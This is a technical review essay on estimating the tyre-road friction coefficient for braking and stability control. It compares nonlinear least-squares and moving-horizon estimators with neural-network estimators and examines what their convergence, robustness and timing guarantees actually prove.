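# Neural-network and nonlinear least-squares estimators in safety-critical vehicle control: convergence, robustness and cost

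## What the estimators do and what a guarantee would mean

The grip between tyres and road limits how hard a car can brake, accelerate and turn. Engineers express this limit as the friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest horizontal force a tyre can transmit divided by the vertical load on it. μ is about 1.0 on dry asphalt and 0.3 or less on ice. Ordinary cars have no sensor for μ, so software has to infer it from measured wheel speeds, accelerations, steering angle and yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis). An algorithm that computes an unmeasured quantity from measured ones is called an estimator.

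There are two families of estimator. One fits a physical tyre model to the last half-second or so of measurements by nonlinear least squares (NLS), which chooses the model's unknowns to minimise the sum of squared differences from the data. The other feeds the same measurements to a neural network trained beforehand. Braking and stability control are safety-critical, so good average accuracy is not enough, and papers on both families claim or deny "guarantees". That word covers at least four different properties, and a method can have one without the others.

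### Why braking and stability control want these numbers

Anti-lock braking (ABS) releases and reapplies the brakes so that the wheels keep turning. A braked wheel turns more slowly than a freely rolling wheel would at the same car speed, and the relative difference is the slip ratio. Braking force peaks at a moderate slip ratio that depends on the road, and a controller can aim for that ratio. *Anti-lock Brake System for Integrated Electric Parking Brake Actuator* (2018) approximates it as 0.05μ + 0.13, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and the constants are fitted to tyre tests. By this formula the best slip ratio changes little, from 0.14 at μ = 0.2 to 0.17 at μ = 0.8. A friction estimate could improve ABS, but ABS can work without one. According to *Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (2010), the controllers in most cars of that time set the brake torque from the wheel's rotational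 acceleration alone, because the car's speed was usually unknown.

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to correct a car that rotates more or less than the driver's steering calls for. Its legal definition requires the system to estimate a quantity it does not measure. Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 126, Revision 3* (2025), which reproduces the US standard, counts a system as ESC only if it can determine the car's yaw rate and estimate its "side slip or side slip derivative with respect to time". The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same wording. The sideslip angle is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, which the standard defines as the arctangent of lateral over longitudinal velocity.

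Friction matters to ESC because ESC acts through tyre forces, although the definition does not mention it. Ahn (2011), in *Robust Estimation of Road Friction Coefficient for Vehicle Active Safety Systems*, points out that active safety systems work well only while the forces they command stay within the friction limit. Designers who do not know μ usually choose conservative settings and give up some performance.

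Overestimating μ is the dangerous error, because the controller then commands more force than the tyre can give. The tyre slides, and more steering no longer produces more sideways force. In *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated this on a 2,411 m track where μ drops from 1.0 to 0.3 after the first 23 m. A predictive controller with μ fixed at 1.0 crashed at 200 m, and one with μ fixed at 0.6 crashed at 262 m. With μ fixed at 0.3, the controller stayed on the road but took 202.7 s to complete the lap, compared with 153.2 s for their adaptive design. They also cite earlier experiments in which a conventional path-tracking controller needed μ to be accurate to within about 2% when driving at the friction limit.

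A late estimate can be as bad as a wrong one. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a highway with μ = 1.0 except for a patch of black ice near obstacles, where μ = 0.25. The friction estimate changes only once the car is on the patch. Braking to a stop is a sound fallback on the dry part but can end in a collision when ice is in the way, because stopping from 100 km/h takes about 39 m at μ = 1.0 and about 157 m at μ = 0.25.

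### How a tyre's force depends on friction

A rolling tyre produces sideways force when it travels in a slightly different direction from the one it points in. The angle between the two directions is the slip angle, α. Each wheel's slip angle follows by geometry from the vehicle's speed, yaw rate, steering angle and sideslip angle, which describes the motion of the whole body.

Plotted against slip angle, the lateral force first rises in a nearly straight line, then bends over and levels off at μF_z, where F_z is the vertical load. The initial slope is the cornering stiffness, C. The brush model derives this curve by treating the tread as a row of elastic bristles. A bristle touches the road at the front edge of the contact patch, sticks there, and bends further and further as the tyre rolls over it. It stays stuck only while the friction under it can resist the bending force. The model's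 pressure profile is a parabola that falls to zero at the rear edge, so the rearmost bristles let go first, and as the slip angle grows the sliding zone spreads forward until the whole patch slides. Adding up the forces gives a formula that both Ahn and Ribeiro, Moutinho and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles*, use. For a positive slip angle, and leaving out the sign that marks the force's direction, it reads:

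F = C tan α · (1 − s + s²/3), where s = C tan α / (3μF_z)

This holds for s below 1. From s = 1 on, the tyre slides completely and F = μF_z.

Multiplying out the brackets shows why friction is hard to estimate. The first term, C tan α, does not contain μ. Friction first appears in the second term, −(C tan α)²/(3μF_z), which shrinks with the square of the slip. Because μ appears only in the product μF_z, an error in the assumed load also causes an opposite error of about the same percentage in the friction estimate.

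The table gives the lateral force on two roads for a tyre with C = 60,000 N/rad and F_z = 4,000 N. It also gives the force for a tyre that is 5% softer (C = 57,000 N/rad) on the road with more grip.

| tan α | μ = 1.0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1.0, softer tyre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 571 N | 542 N | 543 N |
| 0.08 | 3,136 N | 1,984 N | 3,047 N |

At tan α = 0.01, a slip angle of just over half a degree, halving the friction lowers the force by 5%. Fitting the softer tyre on a dry road lowers it by almost exactly the same amount, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that cornering stiffness changes with wear, inflation pressure and temperature. At tan α = 0.08, about 4.6 degrees, halving the friction lowers the force by 1,152 N, while the softer tyre lowers it by only 89 N.

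Averaging reduces random noise but cannot remove the stiffness error. If each force reading carries 100 N of independent noise, the average of 50 readings is still uncertain by about 14 N. Near μ = 1.0, that makes μ uncertain by roughly 0.5 at the smaller slip and 0.01 at the larger.

Excitation is motion strong and varied enough for the measurements to reveal the unknown quantity. Ahn expresses this requirement in terms of sensitivities. The derivative of the force with respect to μ is zero at zero slip, and the derivative with respect to the slip angle is zero once the tyre slides. A method that estimates both quantities therefore works best between these two extremes, but ordinary driving seldom produces such slips and an estimator cannot make the driver produce them.

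Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, quantified the error caused by poor excitation. Four simulated Kalman-filter estimators, which correct their value of μ with each new sample, were wrong by 0.26 to 0.29 on average, even on a route designed for hard braking and pronounced steering. Blocking the corrections whenever the slip was too small to be informative cut the error to between 0.10 and 0.14.

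"Slip-slope" methods may make it possible to estimate friction at low slip. In the brush model the force curve has the same initial slope on every road, but a real tyre's slope can vary with the surface, and these methods infer the friction from it. Ahn built one for slip ratios up to 2%. Ojala has doubts about the approach, since slope estimates tend to be noisy and the slope does not always follow the friction from one surface to another. Where the slope does follow the friction, low-slip data contain some information about μ, but they indicate only the kind of surface, and the estimator has to guess the force limit from that.

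### Two estimators, one window of data

Suppose the software stores the last N samples of slip angle α_k, load F_z,k and lateral force F_k. The forces are estimated from accelerations and other signals because force sensors in tyres are expensive. Ribeiro and colleagues used N = 50 at 100 samples per second, a window of half a second.

The NLS estimate is the value of μ that minimises

Σ [F_model(α_k, F_z,k, μ) − F_k]², summed over k = 1 to N.

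Because the model is nonlinear in μ, a solver has to search for it iteratively. It starts from a guess, usually the previous estimate, finds a direction in which the sum of squared errors decreases, takes a step and repeats. Ahn's version also treats the slip angle at each of the N samples as unknown. It adds a second signal, the self-aligning moment (the torque that tends to turn a slipping wheel back towards its direction of travel), which gives 2N equations for N + 1 unknowns. Moving horizon estimation (MHE) belongs to the same family, but adds a dynamic model and a term that carries over the earlier estimate.

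The network replaces the search with a fixed calculation. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a time-delay neural network (TDNN), a feed-forward network whose inputs are the last N samples of each signal. Here N is 50, and the signals are slip angle and lateral force divided by load. The inputs pass through one layer of 50 nonlinear units to a single output, the estimate of μ. The network's roughly 5,100 weights were fitted to about 200,000 simulated samples with μ from 0.3 to 1.2, which took just under two hours on a desktop computer.

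The network's training algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, is itself a nonlinear least-squares solver, so both families of estimator rely on optimisation. NLS solves a small problem in μ in the vehicle at every sample, whereas the network's designers solve one very large problem in the weights once, offline.

Neither estimator can overcome the limitation shown in the first row of the table. If tan α stays near 0.01 throughout the window, the NLS sum hardly changes with μ, and small errors in stiffness or load determine where the minimum falls. For windows that look alike, a network trained on squared error tends towards the average μ of the corresponding training examples. If the ten friction levels in Ribeiro and colleagues' training set were equally frequent, a window with no information about μ would produce an estimate near 0.75. The network's failure is arguably more dangerous, because a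 steady 0.75 is harder to recognise as an error than a jittery NLS estimate.

Ribeiro and colleagues deal with this by starting both estimators only once the slip angle exceeds 1 degree and holding the estimate of μ at 0.5 until then. Even at 1 degree, halving the friction changes the example tyre's force by only about 9%. In their simulations, both methods underestimated μ at first.

### Four claims behind one word

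"Guaranteed" can mean any of the following.

1. Solver convergence: the iterations reach the minimum of the sum of squares within one sample period.
2. Error convergence: the gap between the estimate and the true μ shrinks over time, and stays within a known bound when the measurements are noisy.
3. Closed-loop stability: the vehicle remains stable when the controller uses the estimate in place of the true value.
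4. Timing: the computation finishes before its deadline every time, on the processor in the vehicle.

A feed-forward network runs no iterative solver once it is in use, so it cannot fail in that way and the solver claim does not apply. The other three claims remain open.

A useful proof of error convergence shows that the error at step k is at most a constant times ρ^k times the initial error, with ρ below 1, plus another constant times the largest noise so far. The constants matter because a loose bound can hold for any estimator. Ojala clips every estimate to between 0.1 and 1, so on any road whose true value is in that range, the error is at most 0.9 even if the estimator outputs random numbers.

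**A solver can converge to a wrong estimate.** If the softer tyre from the table is on a dry road with tan α held at 0.01, an NLS estimator that assumes 60,000 N/rad finds a μ of 0.51. This value reproduces the measured 543 N exactly, so the sum of squares is zero. At tan α = 0.08, the same stiffness error would give a μ of 0.94. Ahn found a milder case of such model mismatch, a difference in form between the assumed model and the system that produced the data. The simulated car's tyres followed the Magic Formula, an empirical curve fitted to tyre tests, but the estimator used the brush model, and its estimate was too high on a road with μ = 1.0.

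The error can also shrink even if the solver repeatedly stops before reaching the minimum. Ahn limits the solver's computing time so that it keeps up with the incoming data. After a sudden drop in friction, for example from 0.7 to 0.2, the starting guess is far off, so the solver runs out of time before reaching the minimum and can take several cycles to catch up. It meets its deadline in every cycle, but until it catches up the friction estimate is too high, which is the dangerous direction. In one pair of simulations, an initial error of 0.3 took 4 s to disappear and an initial error of 0.05 took 2 s; a car at 60 km/h covers 67 m in 4 s. Even a perfect solver would lag somewhat, because a half-second window still contains samples from the old road for half a second after the change.

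A shrinking estimation error does not guarantee that the vehicle is stable if the system is nonlinear. It would for a linear system, because the separation principle lets engineers design the estimator and the controller independently and then connect them. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that nonlinear systems have no general counterpart to this principle. In some nonlinear systems, even a disturbance that decays exponentially can make the state grow without bound.

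Gokhale and colleagues prove a version that holds under certain conditions. Given the exact state, the controller must make the system contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. The observer (an estimator that runs as a dynamical system, updating its last estimate with each new measurement) must also be contracting, and its model must match the real system. There are also limits on how sharply the controller can respond to changes in the estimate, and the system to changes in the control input. If the model has a wrong parameter, an extension of the theorem bounds the error instead of guaranteeing exact convergence. The controller condition looks hard to meet for a car near its grip limit, because a saturated tyre has no additional force available for correction. The theorem does not apply directly to a least-squares fit over a window or to a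 feed-forward network, because neither is an observer of this form.

Control can also succeed while the estimate is wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove that their car's speed, once within 0.05 m/s of its reference, stays there whether or not the friction estimate converges. The proof requires that the tyre parameters lie in a known range (they take μ between 0.2 and 1.05), that disturbances are bounded, and that the tyre can deliver the commanded force. In a separate lemma, they prove that the estimate converges under stricter conditions, including constant parameters, no disturbance, and persistent excitation, which means that the data must provide new information in every time interval of some fixed length.

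Zhou and colleagues do without an accurate estimate by holding back about 1,386 N of force for corrections. The lowest rear-tyre capacity in their assumed range is 1,592 N, so on the slipperiest road only about 200 N would remain for the planned manoeuvre. The bound covers only speed, not lateral position or yaw.

Of the guarantees, the one on timing has the least to do with accuracy. A solver that stops after a fixed number of iterations can meet its deadline even if its estimate is poor, as can a program that always outputs 0.5. A feed-forward network performs the same operations for every input, which makes it easier to prove that it meets its deadline. The relevant figure is the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time the code can take on a given processor. Ribeiro and colleagues report averages and a histogram of times measured on a desktop computer, but no worst-case bound.

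The paper also uses the word "guarantee" in different senses in neighbouring sections. Citing Ahn, it says that NLS "does not always guarantee stability", and it later says that the network is expected to "guarantee the real time performance". The first use refers to how the estimate behaves and the second to computing time. The paper proves neither error convergence nor closed-loop stability for either method, although the two statements together make it look as if the network supplies what NLS lacks.

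## What has been proved about least-squares estimators

Nonlinear least squares (NLS) has no general guarantee of stability, but many theorems give conditions under which least-squares estimators work. Some address whether the solver reaches the minimum for a single window of data and whether that minimum is near the true value. Others bound the error over an unlimited sequence of windows. A car meets some of the theorems' conditions only part of the time.

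### Whether the solver reaches the minimum

Let r be the residual of one sample, meaning the model's force minus the measured force, and let r′ and r″ be its first and second derivatives with respect to μ. The Gauss–Newton method replaces each residual with its tangent line and solves the resulting linear problem exactly. With one unknown, the step is

Δμ = −Σ r·r′ / Σ (r′)²

The Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a positive damping number ν to the denominator:

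Δμ = −Σ r·r′ / (Σ (r′)² + ν)

The Levenberg–Marquardt method keeps a step only if it reduces the sum of squares. After a failed step, the method raises the damping parameter ν and tries a shorter step. After a successful one, it lowers ν. It therefore takes short steps far from the minimum and nearly Gauss–Newton steps close to it.

Near a minimum, each Gauss–Newton step multiplies the remaining distance by about −Σ r·r″ / Σ (r′)², where r is a residual and primes denote derivatives with respect to the fitted parameter. The method converges from nearby starting points if the absolute value of this ratio is below 1. If the model fits the data perfectly, every residual at the minimum is zero, so the ratio is zero and convergence is very fast. With enough damping, Levenberg–Marquardt converges locally to any minimum where the sum of squares curves upwards, even where Gauss–Newton does not, but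 the damping shortens its steps.

The ratio can exceed 1 at low slip. Sensor noise keeps the residuals at about the same size as the slip falls, while r′ and r″ both shrink with the square of the slip. Since the denominator contains r′ twice and the numerator contains r″ only once, the ratio tends to grow. In the brush model, much of this growth cancels because the force at low slip is nearly linear in 1/μ, which brings Σ r·r″ towards zero at a minimum. For the earlier example tyre with residuals of 100 N, the ratio can exceed 1 only at slip angles of a few hundredths of a degree.

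Two other problems appear well before that. One is a poor starting value. If μ* is the value that fits the data, a Gauss–Newton step at low slip takes the estimate from μ to roughly μ(2 − μ/μ*), which is negative whenever the starting value is more than twice μ*. For example, if the car has just moved from dry asphalt (μ = 1.0) to ice (μ = 0.3) with tan α = 0.01, and the solver starts from its previous estimate of 1.0, the first full step gives about −1.2. Levenberg–Marquardt would reject that step and try a shorter one, which takes extra time. Solving for 1/μ instead of μ largely avoids the problem, and the first step then gives μ = 0.31.

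The other problem is that the sum of squares may have no minimum. In the brush model the force cannot exceed C tan α however large μ is, so if the average measured force is higher than that, the sum of squares keeps falling as μ grows. With 100 N of independent noise on each of 50 readings, this happens on a dry road in about 2% of windows at tan α = 0.01 and about 30% at tan α = 0.005. A stiffness error can have nearly the same effect without any noise. If the real tyre is 5% stiffer than the model assumes, the best fit at tan α = 0.01 on a dry road is μ = 12. In such cases the estimate is the upper limit the designer has set for μ.

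Fits with more unknowns can also have several minima. In *IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation*, Ngoune, Toschi and colleagues (2026) estimate a car's sideways speed with the tyre model F = ηF_z sin(Bα), where α is the slip angle, B is a fixed shape factor and η is an unknown grip coefficient. The modelled force starts to fall once Bα passes π/2. With B = 15, slip angles of 0.08 and 0.13 rad (about 4.6 and 7.4 degrees) give the same force. If a solver has to find the slip angle from the force alone, both angles fit equally well, and which one it returns depends on the starting value. Ngoune and colleagues avoid this by choosing B so that the force peaks at a slip angle larger than any in their data.

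### Whether the minimum is the right answer

Jennrich (1969), in *Asymptotic Properties of Non-Linear Least Squares Estimators*, proved that if the solver always finds the lowest minimum, the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows. The main conditions are that the model is correct, the errors are independent with zero mean and equal finite variance, μ lies in a closed and bounded range, and the data identify μ. The data identify μ if the mean squared difference between the forces predicted by the true μ and by any other μ tends to a positive limit as the number of samples grows.

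Wu (1981), in *Asymptotic Theory of Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation*, showed that, for well-behaved noise, a consistent estimator can exist only if the sum of squared differences between the predictions of any two candidate parameter values grows without limit as observations accumulate. When a car drives straight with zero slip, that sum stays at zero, so neither least squares nor a neural network can recover μ from the data.

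At tan α = 0.01 the condition holds, because μ = 1.0 and μ = 0.5 predict forces 29 N apart, and the sum of the squared differences grows with every reading. But consistency only describes the estimator's behaviour with unlimited data. In a window of 50 readings with 100 N of noise each, 29 N is only about two standard errors.

More data will not correct a wrong model. White (1981), in *Consequences and Detection of Misspecified Nonlinear Regression Models*, proved that under fairly mild conditions the estimate still converges, but to the value that minimises the wrong model's mean squared prediction error. That value depends on which inputs occur in the data, which is why the estimate of μ for the softer tyre on a dry road was 0.51 at tan α = 0.01 but 0.94 at 0.08. With an equal mixture of the two, the limit is still 0.94, because the model's prediction is much more sensitive to μ at high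 slip.

The sine model shows that a solver can converge to a wrong estimate. Its force is proportional to η, so with known slip angles r″ is zero and Gauss–Newton finds the minimum in one step, however small the slip. With B = 15, its initial slope on a dry road matches that of the example tyre. When the model is fitted to data from the brush tyre at tan α = 0.01, halving the road friction lowers the fitted η only from 0.95 to 0.91. Stiffness and maximum force rise and fall together in this model, so it overestimates the grip of a tyre that keeps its stiffness on a slippery road. Ngoune and colleagues present η as an effective coefficient that also absorbs modelling errors, and they aim to estimate sideways speed, for which this matters less.

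### Detectability

A car's estimator runs for hours, and each new estimate may depend on earlier ones. To bound its error over time, theorists use a condition on the system itself. Take two trajectories of the same model with the same control inputs. If their disturbances and measured outputs are also similar, their states must draw together. This is incremental input/output-to-state stability (i-IOSS), a form of detectability for nonlinear systems. In its exponential form it says that

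|x_t − x̃_t|² ≤ c₁η^t |x₀ − x̃₀|² + Σ η^(t−1−i) (c₂|w_i − w̃_i|² + c₃|y_i − ỹ_i|²), summed over i = 0 to t − 1

Here x is the state, w the disturbances, y the measured outputs and η a number between 0 and 1. The tilde marks the second trajectory. Older differences count less because they are multiplied by higher powers of η. An unknown parameter such as μ can be included in the state and modelled as constant from one sample to the next.

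Detectability is weaker than observability, which requires the measurements to determine the state within a finite time. In a detectable system, the measurements may not reveal part of the state, as long as any difference in that part dies out by itself.

Knüfer and Müller (2021) showed in *Nonlinear Full Information and Moving Horizon Estimation* that i-IOSS is sufficient for a robustly stable estimator to exist; earlier work had shown that it is necessary. An estimator is robustly stable here if the effect of the initial error fades and the remaining error is bounded in terms of the disturbances, with recent disturbances weighted most heavily.

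According to Hu (2021), in *Generic Stability Implication from Full Information Estimation to Moving-Horizon Estimation*, an estimator could satisfy an earlier version of this definition without its error converging to zero when the disturbances did. Discounting old disturbances fixed that. Full information estimation fits every measurement since the start, which soon takes too much computation. Hu also proved that if it is robustly stable, then MHE with a long enough window is too, at least in a weaker sense that allows a small leftover error.

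### How the theorem sets the window length

Schiller, Muntwiler and colleagues (2022), in *A Lyapunov function for robust stability of moving horizon estimation*, turned this into a design rule. They describe detectability with a Lyapunov function W, which acts as a squared distance between two trajectories. It has to satisfy two inequalities:

|x − x̃|²_P₁ ≤ W(x, x̃) ≤ |x − x̃|²_P₂

W(next) ≤ ηW(now) + |w − w̃|²_Q + |y − ỹ|²_R

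The subscripts are weighting matrices, so |x|²_P means xᵀPx. Apart from the contribution of differences in disturbances and outputs, the distance must shrink by at least the factor η at every step.

The estimator then uses the same weights. For a window of M samples it chooses a starting state and a series of disturbances to minimise

2η^M |x̂_start − earlier estimate|²_P₂ + Σ η^(j−1) (2|ŵ_(t−j)|²_Q + |ŷ_(t−j) − y_(t−j)|²_R), summed over j = 1 to M

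The first term carries over the estimate made M samples ago, and the sum penalises assumed disturbances and misfit to the measurements. Apart from discounting by powers of η, this is an ordinary least-squares objective.

The proof is short:

1. The estimated trajectory and the true one both obey the model, so the second inequality applies to the pair M times in a row.
2. The inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² separates the estimated quantities from the true ones. W is now at most the minimised cost, plus 2η^M times the squared error of M samples ago, plus a disturbance term.
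3. The true trajectory is one of the candidates in the minimisation, so the minimised cost cannot exceed the cost of the truth. That cost is again 2η^M times the old squared error, plus a disturbance term.

Adding the two contributions gives the theorem, in which λ is the largest factor by which the P₂-weighted squared distance can exceed the P₁-weighted one:

W_t ≤ 4λη^M W_(t−M) + 4 Σ η^(j−1) |w_(t−j)|²_Q

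If 4λη^M is below 1, the error bound contracts from one window to the next. The constant 4 comes from the two factors of 2 in steps 2 and 3. *Robust Moving-Horizon Estimation for Nonlinear Systems* (Alessandri, 2025) has a condition with the same constant.

If λ = 5 and η = 0.9, the condition is 20 × 0.9^M < 1, so M must be greater than ln 20 / ln(1/0.9) = 28.4, which means at least 29 samples. At 100 samples per second, the window lasts 0.29 s, within the half second that Ribeiro and colleagues used. These values of λ and η are illustrative and do not describe any particular car. The table shows the theorem's results for this window and longer ones. The last column is the largest possible ratio of the remaining error to a steady disturbance, both measured in the weighted distances above.

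| Samples in window | 4λη^M | Time for the error bound to halve | Largest gain on a steady disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.94 | 6.7 s | 44 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.31 s | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.18 s | 7.4 |

The shortest permitted window is a poor choice because its guaranteed convergence is too slow for a braking manoeuvre. The bounds are also loose. The gains in the table come from an intermediate step of the proof. The final corollary puts the result into a standard form and gives a gain of 354 instead of 9.5 for a window of 50 samples.

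The newer bounds on window length are much tighter than the older ones. Schiller and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated chemical reactor, a common benchmark for estimators. They found a W with λ = 1 and η = 0.91, which requires a window of 15 samples. Three earlier theorems require 119, 142 and more than 8 million samples for the same reactor. With a window of 30 samples, Schiller's estimator recovered from a starting guess of (0.1, 4.5) when the true state was (3, 1), while a standard extended Kalman filter made serious errors. Schiller and colleagues were also the first to verify i-IOSS for this reactor, although many MHE papers had used the reactor as an example. The check consists of matrix inequalities that must hold over the whole range of states, and software can test these inequalities before the estimator runs.

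The theorem does not cover some common friction estimators. A plain NLS fit, such as the one Ribeiro and colleagues used, has no term that carries over the earlier estimate. The previous value may serve as the solver's starting guess, but it does not change where the minimum lies. Schiller and colleagues note that without such a term the system must in general be observable, since the estimator discards everything older than the window. Without that older data, the estimator cannot determine μ when a window contains too little slip.

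### Stopping the solver early

Step 3 of the proof assumes that the solver has found the global minimum. The general MHE problem is not convex, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the solver will find this minimum before the next sample arrives. The proof still holds if the solver returns a solution whose objective value is no higher than that of the true trajectory. Knüfer and Müller relax this further and allow an objective value up to a fixed multiple of the true trajectory's. But as Alessandri points out, nobody can check this condition without knowing the true state and disturbances.

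One way around the problem is to start from an estimator that is already stable. In *A simple suboptimal moving horizon estimation scheme with guaranteed robust stability*, Schiller, Wu and Müller (2022) take an observer with a known Lyapunov function and let the solver adjust only the observer's initial state in the window. By default, this state is the estimate from M samples ago. The solver may stop after any number of iterations, including zero, provided that its result has an objective value no higher than the default's. Software can check this condition.

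The window length M must satisfy 2λη^M + κMη^(2M) < 1, where λ and η now describe the observer and κ increases with the solver's freedom to move away from the default. With λ = 5 and η = 0.9, the window must contain at least 24 samples if κ = 1 and 41 if κ = 100. *Suboptimal nonlinear moving horizon estimation* (2021) gave a similar guarantee, but it required the software to restart the observer at every sample, from a point before the start of the window, and use the observer's output to build a candidate solution.

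This guarantee is never better than the observer's own, because it must hold even when the solver does nothing. As the window grows, the error bound approaches the observer's bound. The method can do better in practice, and in a simulated benchmark a single iteration per sample improved significantly on the observer's estimates. To estimate friction, though, the method first needs a stable observer of μ. *Anytime Proximity Moving Horizon Estimation* (Gharbi, Gharesifard and Ebenbauer, 2020) also proves stability after any number of iterations, starting from a simple observer that can always be constructed, but only for linear systems.

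In real-time iteration, the solver takes one Gauss–Newton step per sample, without an observer, and uses the result as the starting point for the next window. Gharbi and colleagues summarise the convergence proof that existed in 2020, which covers problems without inequality constraints and requires observability and a small enough initial error.

*Locating Contact on Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots From Tendon Measurements Alone* (2026) extends this kind of result to a constrained problem by proving an error bound for an MHE scheme on a flexible robot arm, where different constraints become active as the arm moves. The initial error decays exponentially to a level determined by the disturbances and by a penalty term in the objective function. Each set of active constraints must last for a minimum number of samples, because a change can increase the error and the estimator needs time to reduce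 it again. If each change multiplied the error by 5 and the error shrank by a factor of 0.9 per sample, the minimum would be 16 samples. The initial error must again be below some limit r₀, which the theorem proves exists but does not quantify.

A sudden change in road surface can violate the assumption that the initial error is small. When μ drops from 1.0 to 0.3, the estimator starts again with an error of 0.7, which may be well above r₀. In the single-window example, a full Gauss–Newton step overshot to a negative value after the same drop, and an estimator that takes one step per sample has no time to try a shorter one.

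Alessandri's analysis of imperfect optimisation does not limit the initial error. The solver stops as soon as the gradient of the cost is small, and the squared-error bound grows by a constant ε², which the designer chooses. Once the window is full, the gradient has to fall below

ε η^(M/2) √(1 − 4pη^M)

where p is the weight on the earlier estimate and 4pη^M must be below 1. With p = 5 and η = 0.9, this threshold is 0.068ε for a window of 50 samples and 0.005ε for 100. A longer window improves the other terms of the bound, but the solver has to work more precisely to keep the same ε.

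Alessandri's theorem assumes that the cost function is convex over the whole range of possible states and disturbances. Fitting the friction coefficient μ with the brush model breaks this assumption. At low slip, the sum of squares is convex only for values of μ up to about 1.5 times the one that fits the data. On ice with μ = 0.3, that limit is 0.45, so an estimate left over from a dry road lies where the curve is concave. There the slope flattens with distance from the minimum, so a small gradient may mean that the solver is far from it. Using 1/μ as the unknown makes the low-slip fit nearly convex, but the theorem would also require convexity in the vehicle's other states and the disturbances.

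### A car driving straight

All these theorems assume that the measurements reveal the unknown quantity in some way. Consider two identical cars driving straight at the same constant speed, one on asphalt with μ = 1.0 and one on ice with μ = 0.3. Their slip angles are zero, so their lateral tyre forces are zero and their measured outputs are identical. If μ is part of the state, the i-IOSS inequality requires the difference in μ to shrink towards zero, but it stays at 0.7 while both cars keep going straight. The system is therefore not i-IOSS, and the theorem does not apply for any window length.

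Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023) note in *MHE under parametric uncertainty* that no estimator of a car's state and friction parameters together can be robustly stable. Adding a term that carries over the previous friction estimate does not solve the problem, because each new estimate is then tied only to an earlier estimate, so small errors can accumulate.

They demonstrate the drift on a simple system with one state and one unknown parameter. The two sensors have constant offsets of −0.1 and +0.1. The input is zero except for a pulse every 10,000 steps, so most of the time the measurements consist almost entirely of the offsets. A standard MHE fits these offsets by changing the parameter, which drifts further and further from its true value. The state estimate looks fine until the next pulse, when the wrong parameter causes a burst of error. For a car, the pulse would correspond to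 the first sharp bend or hard evasive turn after a long straight, which is when the controller most needs a good estimate.

Their remedy changes one term in the objective function, so that the estimator penalises the parameter's distance from a fixed prior value instead of from its own earlier estimate. When the data contain no information, the parameter estimate returns to the prior. Muntwiler and colleagues prove that the state error then stays bounded whether or not the driving is informative. The bound contains an extra term proportional to the prior's error. With λ = 5, η = 0.9 and equal weights on states and parameters, that term is about 14 times the prior's error for a window of 50 samples and about 0.8 times for 100.

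The guarantee covers the vehicle's motion, including its sideways speed, but not friction. Muntwiler and colleagues also make the generous assumption that sensors, such as satellite navigation or cameras, supply the car's position and heading. To show that a stable estimator of the motion exists, they compute velocity from the difference between successive positions. In their example, the position noise is up to 0.2 m and the samples are 10 ms apart, so this velocity could be wrong by up to 40 m/s. The estimator still counts as stable because its error is proportional to the noise.

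They also simulated a miniature race car that drives straight, turns right between 3 and 6 seconds, then drives straight again. The prior for the two tyre parameters was twice the true value. With the standard MHE, the parameters drifted on the straight and the speed estimates became poor in the bend. With an extended Kalman filter, one of the two parameters drifted similarly. With the fixed prior, the parameters did not drift, and the errors in forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate were at times more than ten times smaller than with the standard MHE. The Kalman filter was better on forward speed. The fixed prior also keeps pulling the estimate away from the truth, even when the data are good. The simulated estimator used 20 samples and η = 0.9, which satisfies the theorem's window condition only if λ is below about 2.06.

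In *Nonlinear moving horizon estimation for robust state and parameter estimation*, Schiller and Mueller (2023) let the estimator measure the excitation while it runs and adjust the carried-over term accordingly. They prove that the state and parameter errors remain bounded even if the parameters are never excited. For exponential convergence, they need an upper limit on how long poor excitation can last, which nobody can guarantee on a long straight motorway. Muntwiler and colleagues add that the online check requires a stricter assumption, which restricts it to weakly nonlinear systems with small parameter errors. Vehicles can violate both conditions, because a tyre is strongly nonlinear near its grip limit and an unexpected patch of ice causes a large parameter error.

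In the model used by Ngoune and colleagues, the sensitivity of the tyre force to the grip coefficient is F_z sin(Bα), which vanishes at zero slip. They keep the coefficient within fixed bounds and penalise large changes to stop it drifting on straights, and they evaluate the estimator on data with sustained cornering. Sideways speed is hard to estimate near the peak of the tyre-force curve, because the estimator infers it from the way lateral force changes with slip angle, and near the peak the force hardly changes.

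When the data cannot determine friction, the estimate comes from such bounds and priors. The convergence theorems apply only once the tyres have begun to slip, so a car that has driven straight for ten minutes enters an icy bend with a friction estimate that reflects the designer's prior or an older stretch of road.

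## What has been proved about learned estimators

A feed-forward network that takes a fixed window of data as input has two stability properties even before training, but neither concerns accuracy. Networks with more structure have stronger guarantees, each of which depends on an assumption about the approximation error, the model or how the vehicle is driven.

### What holds for any weights

With tanh units, a time-delay neural network (TDNN) like the one Ribeiro and colleagues used computes

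μ̂ = b + Σ v_j tanh(w_j · x + c_j), summed over the 50 hidden units

Here x holds the last N samples of each signal, and b, v_j, w_j and c_j are the trained weights. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the output's magnitude never exceeds |b| + Σ|v_j| for any sensor readings. Since x holds only N samples, a faulty reading stops affecting the estimate after half a second, when it leaves the window.

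The network is stable in the sense that bounded inputs give bounded outputs and old errors vanish completely, but this holds for any weights, including random ones. Its sensitivity to noise is also bounded for any weights. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so a change Δx in the inputs moves the output by at most Σ|v_j||w_j| times |Δx|. Low sensitivity doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a program that always outputs 0.5 has no sensitivity to noise.

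The finite memory is a property of the network only. If the network's slip-angle input comes from an observer, an error in the observer lasts as long as the observer's own memory. A network that takes its previous output as an input has no fixed memory length.

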